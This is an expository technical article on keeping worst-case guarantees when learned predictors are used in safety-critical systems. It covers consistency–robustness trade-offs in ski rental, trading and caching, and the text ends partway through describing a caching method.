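# Keeping worst-case guarantees when learned components enter safety-critical systems

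## Guarantees, learned components and what can go wrong when they meet

A worst-case guarantee is a proved limit on what resources an algorithm or controller can use, how long it can take or how it can behave, and it holds for every input that the proof's assumptions allow. For example, binary search needs at most 20 comparisons to find any entry in a sorted list of a million. Classical methods, meaning hand-designed algorithms and controllers that use no learned model, often have such guarantees, and engineers rely on these guarantees when they use the methods in power stations, aircraft and databases.

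Engineers build a learned component by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. It may forecast tomorrow's water demand, estimate where a database stores a record, or set the angle of a valve. Learned components tend to do better than classical methods on typical inputs, which have patterns that a method built for the worst case ignores. But they seldom come with a proof, so researchers have looked for ways to use a model's output and still keep a worst-case bound on the whole system.

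Foundation models are large, general-purpose learned components, such as language models, that developers adapt to many tasks. They are harder to bound than a small forecasting model, partly because they can output free text. Developers also usually build in randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) points out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies wrote this guidance for the owners of plants and networks. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

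A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage property. CISA gives dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples. Critical infrastructure is a legal category. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* applies the term to systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congress named telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation when it passed the text in 2001. The two categories overlap, but a hospital infusion pump is safety-critical and hardly infrastructure, and the failure of a payment network, which is critical infrastructure, injures nobody directly.

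### Four kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for at least four different things, and a proof of one of them gives none of the others.

The simplest guarantee is correct output. A database lookup, for example, returns the record that matches the key or reports that none exists. This guarantee doesn't cover how long the lookup takes. Lui Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, makes the same distinction for sorting, where correct order is critical and speed is desirable. A limit on time or space, such as the limit of 20 comparisons for binary search, is a separate guarantee.

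Another kind of guarantee is a proven limit on the ratio between an algorithm's cost and what the best possible decisions would have cost. This limit is called the competitive ratio.

The last kind of guarantee is a safety invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment of operation. Suppose a tank holds 100 cubic metres and must never overflow. Water flows in at no more than 2 cubic metres a minute, and the inlet valve takes 4 minutes to close. If the controller starts closing the valve when the level reaches 90 cubic metres, at most 8 more can enter, so the level never exceeds 98. This proof covers every pattern of inflow within the limit.

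A bounded cost ratio does not bound physical harm. A pumping algorithm that never spends more than twice the lowest possible electricity bill can still let the tank overflow, because the bill does not include overflow. Adding a price for spilled water helps only partly. If even the best plan would spill 500 cubic metres in a flood, a ratio of 2 allows 1,000, and when water and electricity are combined into one total, savings on electricity can offset a larger spill. The ratio also applies only to the total over a whole run, so it does not rule out an overflow at a particular minute. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly insist on separating limits on running time from competitive ratios in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of algorithms that use predictions.

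### Decisions without knowledge of the future

Competitive ratios come from the study of online algorithms, which have to make each decision as their input arrives, without seeing what comes next. For example, a scheduler picks the next job before anyone knows how long the jobs will run. A cache, which is a small, fast memory, has to discard one item to make room for another without knowing which items will be requested next.

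For a sequence of inputs σ, write cost(σ) for what the algorithm pays and OPT(σ) for what the best decisions would have cost with full knowledge of σ. The algorithm has competitive ratio c if

cost(σ) ≤ c · OPT(σ) for every sequence σ.

The textbook example is ski rental. A skier who does not know how long the season will last can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units. If b is 10, the break-even rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the season ends within nine days, the skier has paid the least possible. If it lasts longer, the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19, which is 1.9 times the cost of buying on the first day. No other fixed rule has a lower worst-case ratio. Each rule sets a day to buy, and the season can end on that day. A skier who buys on day 5 would then have paid 14 when renting would have cost 5, and one who buys on day 11 would have paid 20 when 10 would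 have been enough.

For a general price b, the break-even ratio is 2 − 1/b, which researchers round to 2. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) recall in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* that choosing the buying day at random can lower the ratio to about 1.58. That figure is an average over the random draws, and an unlucky draw can cost more.

Online algorithms designed to protect against every possible future are conservative, and their competitive ratios can be too weak to be of much use. For a cache that holds k items, the competitive ratio of any deterministic algorithm grows at least linearly with k. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018) observe in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* that almost any reasonable strategy achieves a ratio of that order, so the ratio does not distinguish caches that work well in practice from those that do not. Losses on real request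 sequences are far smaller than in the worst case, and it is tempting to use a model to forecast the next requests.

The simplest way to use a forecast is to follow it. In ski rental this means buying on the first day if the predicted season is at least b days long, and otherwise renting to the end. Kumar and colleagues show that this costs at most the optimum plus the prediction error, counted in days, so a skier with a perfect forecast pays the optimum. But the ratio of the skier's cost to the optimum has no upper limit. If b is 10, the forecast is 5 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 in rent when buying would have cost 10.

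### Why a high test score is not a bound

A test score is an average over a sample, so even a perfect score leaves room for failure. If a model handles 10,000 independent test inputs without error, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. A controller that consults the model once a second does so 86,400 times a day, so that rate would produce about 26 errors a day. This calculation also assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

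The first problem is rare inputs. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and Lykouris and Vassilvitskii note that this may reduce the error on most inputs while allowing larger errors on a few outliers. They show that a caching algorithm that simply follows the predictions can perform very badly even when the average error is low. In a waterworks or a power grid, the outliers include storms and equipment faults, when a wrong decision does the most damage. These events also provide the least data, and CISA lists the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases among the obstacles to good industrial datasets.

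Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The statistical theory behind test scores assumes that both come from the same source. This assumption fails whenever someone changes a plant's production process, and operators call the resulting loss of accuracy model drift. Zhao and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases from cloud computing. In one, software reserves too many servers after the workload changes because it relies on past traffic. In the other, a database uses a slow method to answer a query because a reorganisation of its tables has made an estimate obsolete. In both cases, the model has not changed since it was tested, and its scores were accurate then.

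Some shifts are deliberate. An attacker can search for inputs on which a model errs, or hide instructions in text that a language model will process (prompt injection). Average accuracy on ordinary inputs does not predict how a model performs in such cases, because the attacker chooses the input. Worst-case analysis covers these cases because the competitive ratio is defined over every input sequence, including any that an adversary composes.

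The last source of trouble is the model's own influence on the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this effect. If a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, that road fills up and stops being the fastest. A bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default makes their default more likely. Formally, a map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that arises once θ is in use. Retraining on the new data gives a new model, which shifts the data again. If the loss function and the map are smooth enough, and the loss has the right curvature, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that has the lowest loss on the data it induces. A different model may still have a lower loss on the data it would induce. These results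 concern average loss, so they give no worst-case bound, even for a stable model.

Outside causes such as seasons, policy changes and markets also shift the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the data as a mixture of this drift and the response to the deployed model, with a weight between 0 and 1 for their relative strength. An operator who sees accuracy fall may not be able to tell which of the two is responsible, and they need different remedies. Retraining suits a change of season, but it helps less when the model's own actions have limited the data. If a pump controller has kept a reservoir between 40 and 60 percent full for years, its logs contain almost nothing about a reservoir at 95 percent, so a model retrained on them is weakest where the reservoir might overflow. For this kind of feedback, Zhao and colleagues call for a model of the specific problem rather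 than a general appeal to distribution shift.

### Classical guarantees have assumptions too

Classical methods, like learned ones, can fail badly, because every guarantee rests on assumptions that may be false. Binary search on an unsorted list can miss an entry that is there. The tank overflows if the level sensor sticks at 80, or if a burst main upstream doubles the inflow. The ski-rental ratio depends on the price staying fixed and the skis never breaking.

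A less obvious example is the standard database index, a B-tree, which maps a key to a small block of records guaranteed to contain the matching record if it exists. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) points out that this guarantee covers only the keys already stored. When new records arrive, the database has to rebalance the tree before the guarantee holds again, which the paper compares to retraining a model.

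The two cases differ mostly in how well someone can check the assumption. A single pass through a list shows whether it is in order. An engineer can measure how long a valve takes to close, and can size the inlet pipe so that the inflow stays below a limit. Nobody can verify today that next month's demand will resemble last year's. This suggests writing the proof so that it assumes nothing about the learned component and relies only on assumptions about parts that people can inspect. Some assumptions always remain. For designs in which a simple component backs up a complex one, Sha requires a proof that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers have listed; the guarantee does not cover faults they left out.

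### Three separate beginnings

The oldest of the three main lines of work began with ordinary software. In *IEEE Software*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity in how programmers build software makes a system robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead. In his later, simple example, a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify may rearrange a list, but a small verified layer prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if a timer runs out first, a slow, verified program sorts the list.

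The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that the proof would hold even if a human did the sorting. Another of his examples is a patient who controls a morphine pump by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump must still be safe. The Simplex architecture applies this idea to moving machines. A monitor lets a complex controller act only while a simple one could still take over safely.

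Database researchers developed learned indexes to make lookups faster. Kraska and colleagues observed that an index is already a model, since it maps a key to a position with limited error. They replaced the B-tree with small neural networks and other fitted functions, and kept lookups correct by searching around the predicted position. They reported speeds up to 70 percent higher than those of well-tuned B-trees, with about a tenth of the memory. They measured this speedup on read-only data, and no theorem guarantees it.

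Algorithms with predictions started in theoretical computer science at about the same time. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii proved that a modified classical caching algorithm can make almost no assumptions about its predictor, improve as the predictions improve, and stay close to the best classical ratio when they are worthless. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar followed at the NeurIPS conference in 2018 with ski rental and job scheduling, and used two terms that have since become standard. Consistency is the ratio under a perfect prediction, and robustness is the ratio that holds however wrong the prediction is. None of the caching techniques carried over to their problems, an early sign that each new problem would need its own proof.

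Both theory papers cite the work on learned indexes, and Lykouris and Vassilvitskii open with a binary search that starts at the position a model predicts. Neither paper mentions Sha in its related work, although his sorting system has much the same structure. The guarantees still differ, since Sha's designs protect correctness and safety while algorithms with predictions mostly bound performance. Learned indexes fit neither description well. Zhao and colleagues, who searched the literature up to September 2026, still class them as a neighbouring field, because an error limit checked on one fitted model is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds for arbitrary predictions.

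## The price of trusting a prediction: consistency against robustness

Suppose an algorithm receives a prediction y of an unknown quantity x, such as the length of a ski season in days. Let ALG(x, y) be its cost when the truth is x and the prediction is y, and let OPT(x) be the lowest possible cost for someone who knows x. In these terms, consistency is

c = the largest value of ALG(x, x) / OPT(x) over all x.

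Robustness also allows for wrong predictions:

r = the largest value of ALG(x, y) / OPT(x) over all x and all y.

For a randomised algorithm, ALG is the average cost over the algorithm's own random draws.

Real forecasts usually fall between exact and as bad as possible, and a smoothness bound covers these cases. It has the form ALG(x, y) ≤ f(η) · OPT(x), where η measures the prediction error, often relative to OPT(x), and f never falls as η grows. Zhao and colleagues warn that smoothness does not imply robustness. If f is unbounded, the guarantee does not limit the damage from a very bad forecast. For example, blindly following the forecast in ski rental is smooth but has no finite robustness.

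Even when robustness is finite, it is usually worse than the best classical ratio, and how much worse depends on how close to 1 the consistency has to be.

### Ski rental without a forecast

The earlier example with a price of 10 extends to any price B. If the skier buys on day t, the worst case is that the season ends that day. The skier has then paid t − 1 + B, while the optimal cost is the smaller of t and B.

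If t is at most B, the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/t, which falls as t grows and reaches 2 − 1/B at t = B. If t is greater than B, the ratio is (t − 1 + B)/B, which is at least 2. The break-even rule, t = B, therefore gives the lowest ratio at every price.

### Letting the forecast move the buying day

Kumar and colleagues still set the buying day in advance but let the forecast shift it. Before the season starts, the skier chooses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast y is at least B, the skier buys at the start of day ⌈λB⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If y is less than B, the skier waits until the start of day ⌈B/λ⌉ to buy.

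A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. With λ = 1, the algorithm follows the break-even rule whatever the forecast, and with λ = 0 it follows the forecast blindly (Vitercik, 2024, lecture notes *Algorithms with predictions*).

When the forecast is for a long season, the skier plans to buy on day k = ⌈λB⌉. A skier who buys that day pays k − 1 + B in total, which is less than (1 + λ)B because k − 1 is less than λB. If the season does last at least B days, the optimum is B and the ratio stays below 1 + λ. If the forecast is wrong, the worst season ends on day k. The optimum is then k, and the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/k, which is less than 1 + 1/λ because k is at least λB.

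If the forecast is for a short season, the skier plans to rent until day ⌈B/λ⌉ and then buy. When the season does end before day B, the skier only rents and pays the optimum. When it lasts longer, the skier may end up buying, but the total cost is less than B/λ + B and the optimum is B, so the ratio is again below 1 + 1/λ. The rule therefore has consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ.

The consistency argument requires only that the forecast and the actual number of days fall on the same side of B. If B is 100, a forecast of 300 days for a season of 150 therefore does no harm.

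For B = 100, the rule gives these figures, with the general bounds in brackets:

| λ | Buying day after a long forecast | Buying day after a short forecast | Worst ratio if the forecast is right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.99 (2) | 1.99 (2) |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.49 (1.5) | 2.99 (3) |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.09 (1.1) | 10.99 (11) |

As λ falls, each further saving from a correct forecast brings a larger increase in the worst-case cost. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the cost of a correctly forecast long season from 199 to 149, but raises the worst cost after a wrong forecast of a short season from 199 to 299. Lowering λ further to 0.1 saves another 40 units when the long season is correctly forecast, but raises the worst cost to 1,099.

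The rule is also smooth. Kumar and colleagues show that the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT), where η is the error in days. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, lower the factor in front of η/OPT from 1/(1 − λ) to 1 + λ. For a cautious skier with λ = 0.9, the factor drops from 10 to 1.9. Suppose B is 100, λ is 0.5, the forecast is 100 days and the season lasts 90. The skier buys on day 50 and pays 149, which is 1.66 times the optimum of 90. The improved bound is 1.67 and the original is 1.72.

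### Why no deterministic rule does better

When B is large, no rule can reach consistency 1.1 with a robustness of, say, 5. Wei and Zhang (2020) prove this in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, and two earlier papers had also reached the result.

Suppose a deterministic rule has consistency 1 + λ, with λ below 1, and the forecast y is greater than (1 + λ)B. If the forecast is exact, the optimal cost is B, so a skier who follows the rule can pay at most (1 + λ)B. Renting to the end costs y, which exceeds this limit, so the skier must buy on some day t. The total cost is then t − 1 + B, which stays within the limit only if t is at most λB + 1. Because λ is below 1 and both t and B are whole numbers, the skier must buy no later than day B.

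Now suppose the season ends on day t instead. The skier still buys that morning, having had the same forecast and information as before. The ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/t, which is at least 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1). For λ = 0.1, this lower bound is 10 when B is 100 and 10.99 when B is 10,000, and it tends to 11 as B grows. More computing power does not help, because the skier has to decide before anything distinguishes the two seasons.

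A pair of consistency and robustness is Pareto-optimal if no algorithm can improve on both. For large B, every point on the curve (1 + λ, 1 + 1/λ) is Pareto-optimal among deterministic rules.

### What randomisation changes

A skier who draws the buying day at random can do better on average. Under the randomised rule of Kumar and colleagues, the skier draws a day between 1 and roughly λB if the forecast is long, or between 1 and roughly B/λ if it is short, with later days more likely in both cases. For large B, the consistency is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and the robustness is 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). At λ = 1, both equal the classical randomised ratio of about 1.58.

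Wei and Zhang prove that this curve is also the best possible for large B. They treat the probability of buying on each day as a variable, which turns consistency and robustness into linear constraints, and then determine when some set of probabilities can satisfy them all. They find that an algorithm with robustness γ must have a consistency of at least γ · ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). If a robustness of 3 is acceptable, the best consistency is 1.22 with randomisation and 1.5 without. For a robustness of 11, the figures are 1.05 and 1.1. The exact bounds for smaller B are slightly weaker. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues corrected their robustness formula, which raised the robustness for B = 100 and λ = 0.5 from 2.58 to 2.61.

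These are averages, and they assume that whoever sets the season's length does not know the random draw. With B = 100 and λ = 0.5, a skier with a forecast of a long season buys on the first day with probability about 1.5 percent. If the season ends that evening, the skier has paid 100 times the optimum. An operator who makes thousands of small decisions can accept this, since the losses average out. For a single large purchase, the deterministic rule may be preferable, because its ratio never exceeds 3.

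Choosing at random whether to trust a forecast does not guarantee robustness either. Zhao and colleagues consider an algorithm that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to follow the forecast blindly or ignore it. Blind following has no worst-case bound, so the algorithm's average performance over the coin toss has none, even if the coin rarely selects blind following.

Exact trade-offs between consistency and robustness are known for randomised algorithms in only a few problems. One is online bidding, in which a player submits rising bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, and pays for all of them. A scheduler that restarts a job with ever longer time limits faces the same problem. Without predictions, the best competitive ratio is 4 for deterministic algorithms and about 2.72 for randomised ones. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse,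 Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) determines the best consistency for every robustness above about 2.89. A randomised bidder who accepts a robustness of 4 can reach a consistency of about 1.2.

### Choosing λ

The simplest way to choose λ is to start from the worst loss an operator can accept. A skier who can accept paying four times the optimum sets 1 + 1/λ = 4, which gives λ = 1/3 and a consistency of 1.33. This method doesn't require knowing how accurate the forecasts are.

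An operator who does know how often the forecasts are wrong can choose λ to limit the average ratio instead. Suppose the forecast falls on the wrong side of B with probability p, where p is less than one half. The ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right and 1 + 1/λ when it is wrong, so on average it is at most

(1 − p)(1 + λ) + p(1 + 1/λ) = 1 + (1 − p)λ + p/λ.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives 1 − p = p/λ², so the best choice is λ = √(p/(1 − p)). The bound is then 1 + 2√(p(1 − p)), which Benomar and Perchet published in 2023. For p = 0.01, the best λ is about 0.1 and the bound is about 1.2. For p = 0.1, they are 1/3 and 1.6. As p approaches one half, λ approaches 1 and the forecast becomes useless.

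The worst-case model allows any forecast on any day and assigns no probabilities, so the operator has to estimate p from past forecasts, and the estimate can be wrong. For a given λ, the average bound is better than the classical 2 only if p is below λ/(1 + λ), which is about 9 percent at λ = 0.1. If an operator chose λ = 0.1 believing that p was 1 percent, but the forecasts are now wrong 10 percent of the time, the average bound rises to 2.09. The robustness of 11 still holds, but the operator would have a better average guarantee without forecasts.

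It also takes time to show that p is small. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent requires about 300 independent forecasts without an error. A skier with one season a year will never have that many. A data centre that decides every minute whether to switch off an idle server has 300 forecasts within hours, but forecasts made minutes apart are hardly independent. The operator also cannot adjust λ to the error as it happens. Zhao and colleagues point out that the error is unknown when the decision is due, so adaptive trust needs an observable substitute for the error and its own proof.

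Benomar and Perchet's 2025 paper lowers the average bound by having the skier buy on day B after a short forecast, instead of waiting until day B/λ. A wrong short forecast then costs at most twice the optimum. At p = 0.01 and with the best λ, the bound falls from 1.2 to about 1.105. Consistency and robustness stay the same for any given λ.

The drawback of the modified rule is that a small forecast error can sharply increase the cost. Take B = 100, λ = 0.5, a forecast of 99 days and a season of 100. Under the original rule, the skier is still renting on day 100 and pays 100 in total, which is optimal. The modified rule has the skier buy that morning and pay 199, so an error of one day nearly doubles the cost. A second parameter lets the operator set the buying day anywhere between B and B/λ, trading better average performance against a more gradual decline as the forecast error grows.

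### Brittleness

In some problems the loss of smoothness is far worse. For example, a technician may have to find a fault on a long, straight cable, starting somewhere in the middle without knowing the fault's direction or distance. The best classical strategy is to walk in one direction, turn back, walk twice as far in the other direction, and keep doubling the distance at each turn. The total distance walked is at most 9 times the direct distance to the fault.

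An algorithm that Benomar and Perchet analyse scales the turning points so that one of them falls exactly on the predicted position of the fault. In one setting, its consistency is 3 and its robustness is still 9. But if the fault lies a single step beyond the predicted point, the technician turns back just before reaching the fault and walks a long way in the opposite direction before returning. The ratio then jumps from 3 to nearly 9.

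Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm brittle if its worst-case ratio equals its robustness r no matter how small a nonzero limit is placed on the forecast's relative error. Real forecasts almost always contain some error, so in practice a brittle algorithm guarantees only r, which can be worse than the guarantee of a classical method that uses no forecast.

The term comes from *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which studies one-way trading. In this problem, a trader sells a fixed amount of something in portions as prices arrive one at a time, then sells whatever remains at the last price. For example, the trader could be a battery operator with a day's stored energy to sell. In a simpler version, one-max search, the operator has to sell everything at a single price.

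Suppose prices lie between 1 and 100. The best classical rule for a single sale accepts the first price of at least 10, the geometric mean of the two limits, and earns at least a tenth of the highest price. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) adds a forecast of the highest price and finds the best trade-off between consistency and robustness. For these limits, the two multiply to 100, so a seller can have a consistency of 2 with a robustness of 50. With that choice, the rule waits for a price of at least 50 if the forecast is 50 or more.

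Now suppose the forecast is 50 and the prices are 49.99 and then 1. The operator refuses 49.99, has to accept 1, and earns about a fiftieth of what was possible, although the forecast was off by only 0.02 percent. The classical rule would have sold at 49.99.

Selling in portions gives a far better trade-off between consistency and robustness. With the same price limits and a robustness of 10, Sun and colleagues' formula allows a consistency of about 1.17. But Elenter and colleagues proved that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for one-way trading is brittle. Roughly, anything sold before the predicted peak lowers the earnings at the peak, so an algorithm with the best possible consistency sells only as much on the way up as its robustness requires. If prices turn just before the predicted peak, the algorithm has earned only the guaranteed minimum and must sell the rest at the last price.

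One remedy is to give up a little consistency. In the cable search, Benomar and Perchet multiply the predicted distance by a random factor greater than 1, so that the technician usually walks past the predicted point. A parameter ρ sets the size of the overshoot. With ρ = 0.5, the consistency worsens from 3 to 4 on average, but if the fault lies 1 percent beyond the prediction, the technician now walks at most 4.24 times the direct distance on average, instead of nearly 9 times. The robustness of 9 still holds for every draw of the random factor.

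For the single sale, they lower the acceptance price by a random amount, up to 39 percent when ρ is 0.5. The operator in the example would then almost certainly have sold at 49.99. This protection weakens the guarantees more than it does in the cable search. Both bounds get worse by about 27 percent, with consistency going from 2 to 2.5 and robustness from 50 to 64.

Elenter and colleagues make smoothness part of the specification, so the user states in advance how fast performance may decline as the prediction error grows. For the single sale, *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) gives deterministic algorithms that are both Pareto-optimal and smooth. This is impossible for one-way trading, where a designer has to give up Pareto-optimality to get any protection against small errors.

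### Problems in which trust costs more

Online vertex cover, which includes ski rental as a special case, has the same trade-off. For example, an operator might place monitoring devices at the junctions of a growing network so that every link has a device on at least one end. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (Lu, Ren and Liu, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm with consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ, and proves that this trade-off is optimal. The paper defines consistency relative to the solution the advice recommends, even when that solution is not optimal. When it is optimal, the definition agrees with the usual one.

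In other problems, trusting a prediction weakens the worst-case guarantee far more. Metrical task systems are a broad class of problems, including caching, in which an algorithm incurs a penalty both for its current state and for moving to another. Christianson, Shen and Wierman (2023), in *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, show that staying within a factor 1 + ε of the advice makes the robustness bound exponential in 1/ε, and that this is unavoidable in general. Halving ε roughly squares the bound, whereas halving λ in ski rental roughly doubles the corresponding bound.

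A result from October 2026 concerns a problem that large electricity customers face. Data centres and factories often pay an energy charge for what they use and a demand charge for their highest draw in the billing period. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, model a customer who has to buy one unit of energy over T rounds. In round t the customer sees a price p_t, which lies between known limits L and U, and decides on an amount x_t to buy. The bill is

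p_1x_1 + … + p_Tx_T + C · (the largest x_t),

where C is the rate of the demand charge. Low prices are a reason to buy a lot at once, but a large purchase sets a peak that no later decision can undo.

The difficulty of the problem depends on the quantity

κ = U/(L + C/T).

The denominator is a lower bound on the bill, because a unit of energy costs at least L and the peak is at least 1/T, even when purchases are spread evenly. So κ is the ratio of the highest energy price to the lowest possible bill. Without predictions, the best competitive ratio grows like the square root of κ. Bibbens and colleagues give an algorithm with a ratio of at most 2√κ and prove that no algorithm can go below √κ/(2√3).

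With advice, an algorithm that has consistency 1 + ε must have a robustness of at least

max{1, √κ/(2√3), κ/(12(1 + ε))}.

No ratio can be below 1. The square-root term carries over from the problem without predictions, because arbitrary advice may be worthless. The last term is the loss from trusting the advice, and its proof compares two scenarios. In both, the advice is to spread all purchases evenly over the first half of the period, when prices are moderate. Following it costs U/(2(1 + ε)) in total.

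In one scenario, the price then jumps to U and the advice is optimal. Consistency limits the customer's spending to U/2. Any energy not yet bought now costs U per unit, so the customer must have bought at least half the energy in the first half of the period. In the other scenario, the price falls to L. The customer had the same information during the first half, so has again bought at least half the energy and spent at least U/(4(1 + ε)). Someone who had waited would have paid at most 3(L + C/T) for all of it. Dividing the two amounts gives κ/(12(1 + ε)).

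For κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the three terms are 1, about 2.9 and about 7.6, so the robustness is at least about 7.6, less than the 11 required in ski rental at the same consistency. In ski rental the figure stays at 11 however expensive the skis are, but here the bound grows in proportion to κ, to about 76 for κ = 1,000 and about 758 for κ = 10,000. The algorithm without predictions guarantees 200 for κ = 10,000. When prices vary widely, trusting a prediction therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee far more in this problem than in ski rental.

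The best possible robustness is still unknown. The algorithm that Bibbens and colleagues propose guarantees a robustness of 2κ when ε is below 1, so for κ = 100 and ε = 0.1 the best possible value lies between 7.6 and 200. The algorithm achieves its guarantee by limiting how much the customer may buy in any one round. For larger ε, it also sets a budget for purchases that follow the advice. Buying a weighted average of what the advice and a robust algorithm recommend can give a weaker guarantee, because the customer takes on a fixed share of the advice's peak, and with a high demand charge the resulting bound can grow with the number of rounds as well.

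Bibbens and colleagues tested the algorithms on historical prices from four US grid regions, with periods of 96 quarter-hours. They derived the advice from day-ahead prices, set L to zero and set C to half of U, so κ was 192. For ε = 0.1, the lower bound on robustness is then about 14.5. On average, though, the algorithms that used advice came within about 20 percent of the optimum, and following the advice blindly did about as well as the variants that relied on it most. When the researchers corrupted the advice, the cost of blind following rose in proportion to the corruption, while the cost of the proposed algorithm rose more slowly. The proofs assume that no price exceeds U, but the tests set U to the 99th percentile of past prices, so the guarantee did not cover the most extreme price spikes.

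## Switching between a learned and a classical policy when past decisions carry over

The skier makes one lasting decision, the purchase. Many systems make thousands, and each one changes the state in which the next is made. This complicates following a model until it does badly and then switching to a classical method. If the model has filled a cache with useless items, the classical method has to start with that cache, but its guarantee assumes that it made all the earlier decisions. A physical machine may already have reached a state from which no fallback can save it. The Simplex architecture addresses this problem.

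### Caching without predictions

A cache has k slots for pages of equal size. A request for a page in the cache is a hit. A request for any other page is a miss, and the system has to fetch the page and, if the cache is full, evict another to make room. Eviction policies are scored by their number of misses. If all future requests are known, Belady's rule (1966) minimises this number by evicting the page whose next request is furthest in the future.

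Without this knowledge, no deterministic policy can have a competitive ratio below k. Suppose a program uses k + 1 pages and always requests the one missing from the cache. The policy then misses on every request. On the same sequence, Belady's rule misses at most once in k requests, because the k − 1 pages it keeps are all requested again before the one it evicts. LRU (least recently used), a common policy, evicts the page that has gone longest without a request, and its ratio is exactly k.

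Randomised policies can achieve a competitive ratio of H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows logarithmically in k, and none can do better. For k = 100, H_k is about 5.2, compared with LRU's bound of 100. As in ski rental, the randomised bound holds on average over the policy's random draws.

### Blind trust and coin tosses

The simplest learned policy predicts when each page will next be requested and applies Belady's rule to the predictions. Its consistency is 1, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, using a two-slot cache, that it has no finite robustness.

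Suppose a two-page cache holds pages a and b, and the program then requests c, b, c, b and so on. It is best to evict a at the first request, because every later request is then a hit. But if the model keeps predicting that a will be requested next, the policy evicts b to make room for c, then c to make room for b, and so on. Over a million requests it misses a million times, while the optimal policy misses once.

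Choosing at random at the start between this policy and a classical one also fails here. Even a 1 percent chance of blind following adds 10,000 misses to the average in the example, and that number grows as more requests arrive, while the optimum stays at one miss. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a mixture at least avoids the overhead of moving between caches, because it keeps the policy it starts with. A system that changes policy while it runs incurs that overhead.

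### What a switch costs

After a single switch to LRU, whatever the cache contains at that moment, LRU incurs at most k more misses than it would have from the best possible start. An operator who never switches back loses the benefit of the model after one bad spell, but one who does may incur these extra misses repeatedly.

A policy Alexander Wei published in 2020 simulates both blind following and LRU and follows whichever has had fewer misses so far. It has consistency 2 and robustness 2k, so for k = 100 its worst-case bound is 200, twice that of LRU alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak bound to the comparison with LRU, which may itself be doing much worse than the optimum. The model can therefore make many mistakes before blind following has more misses than LRU.

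Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, treat the problem for all metrical task systems. In caching, a state is a set of k pages, and the distance between two states is the number of pages to replace. The predictor recommends a state at each step. If a deterministic classical algorithm has ratio α, they obtain a combined algorithm with a ratio of at most

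9 · min{α, 1 + 4η/OPT},

where η is the total distance between the recommended states and those of an optimal solution.

The factor of 9 comes from a doubling scheme. Both policies run in simulation from the same starting state. The system follows the first until its simulated cost exceeds 1, the second until its cost exceeds 2, the first again until its cost exceeds 4, and so on. A switch costs no more than undoing the first policy's moves back to the common start and then repeating the second policy's moves, and the simulated costs include these moves. The arithmetic is the same as in the cable search, where the technician doubles the distance at each turn, so the total is at most 9 times the cost of the policy with the lower cost.

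The bound is still 9 even when the predictions are perfect. Antoniadis and colleagues use randomisation to replace the 9 with 1 + ε, for any ε up to 1/4, but this adds a fixed term of order D/ε, where D is the largest possible cost of one move. For a cache with 100 slots, D is 100, so at ε = 0.1 the added term is 1,000 misses, up to a constant factor. That hardly matters over a billion requests, but on a short run it can exceed the number of misses that the predictions save.

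### Guard: overriding single evictions

Guard, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, never switches to another policy's cache. It runs alongside a learned policy and overrides individual evictions, in phases:

1. At the start of a phase, Guard labels every page in the cache as old.
2. If the program requests a missing page that has not left the cache during this phase, the model chooses which page to evict from those without protection.
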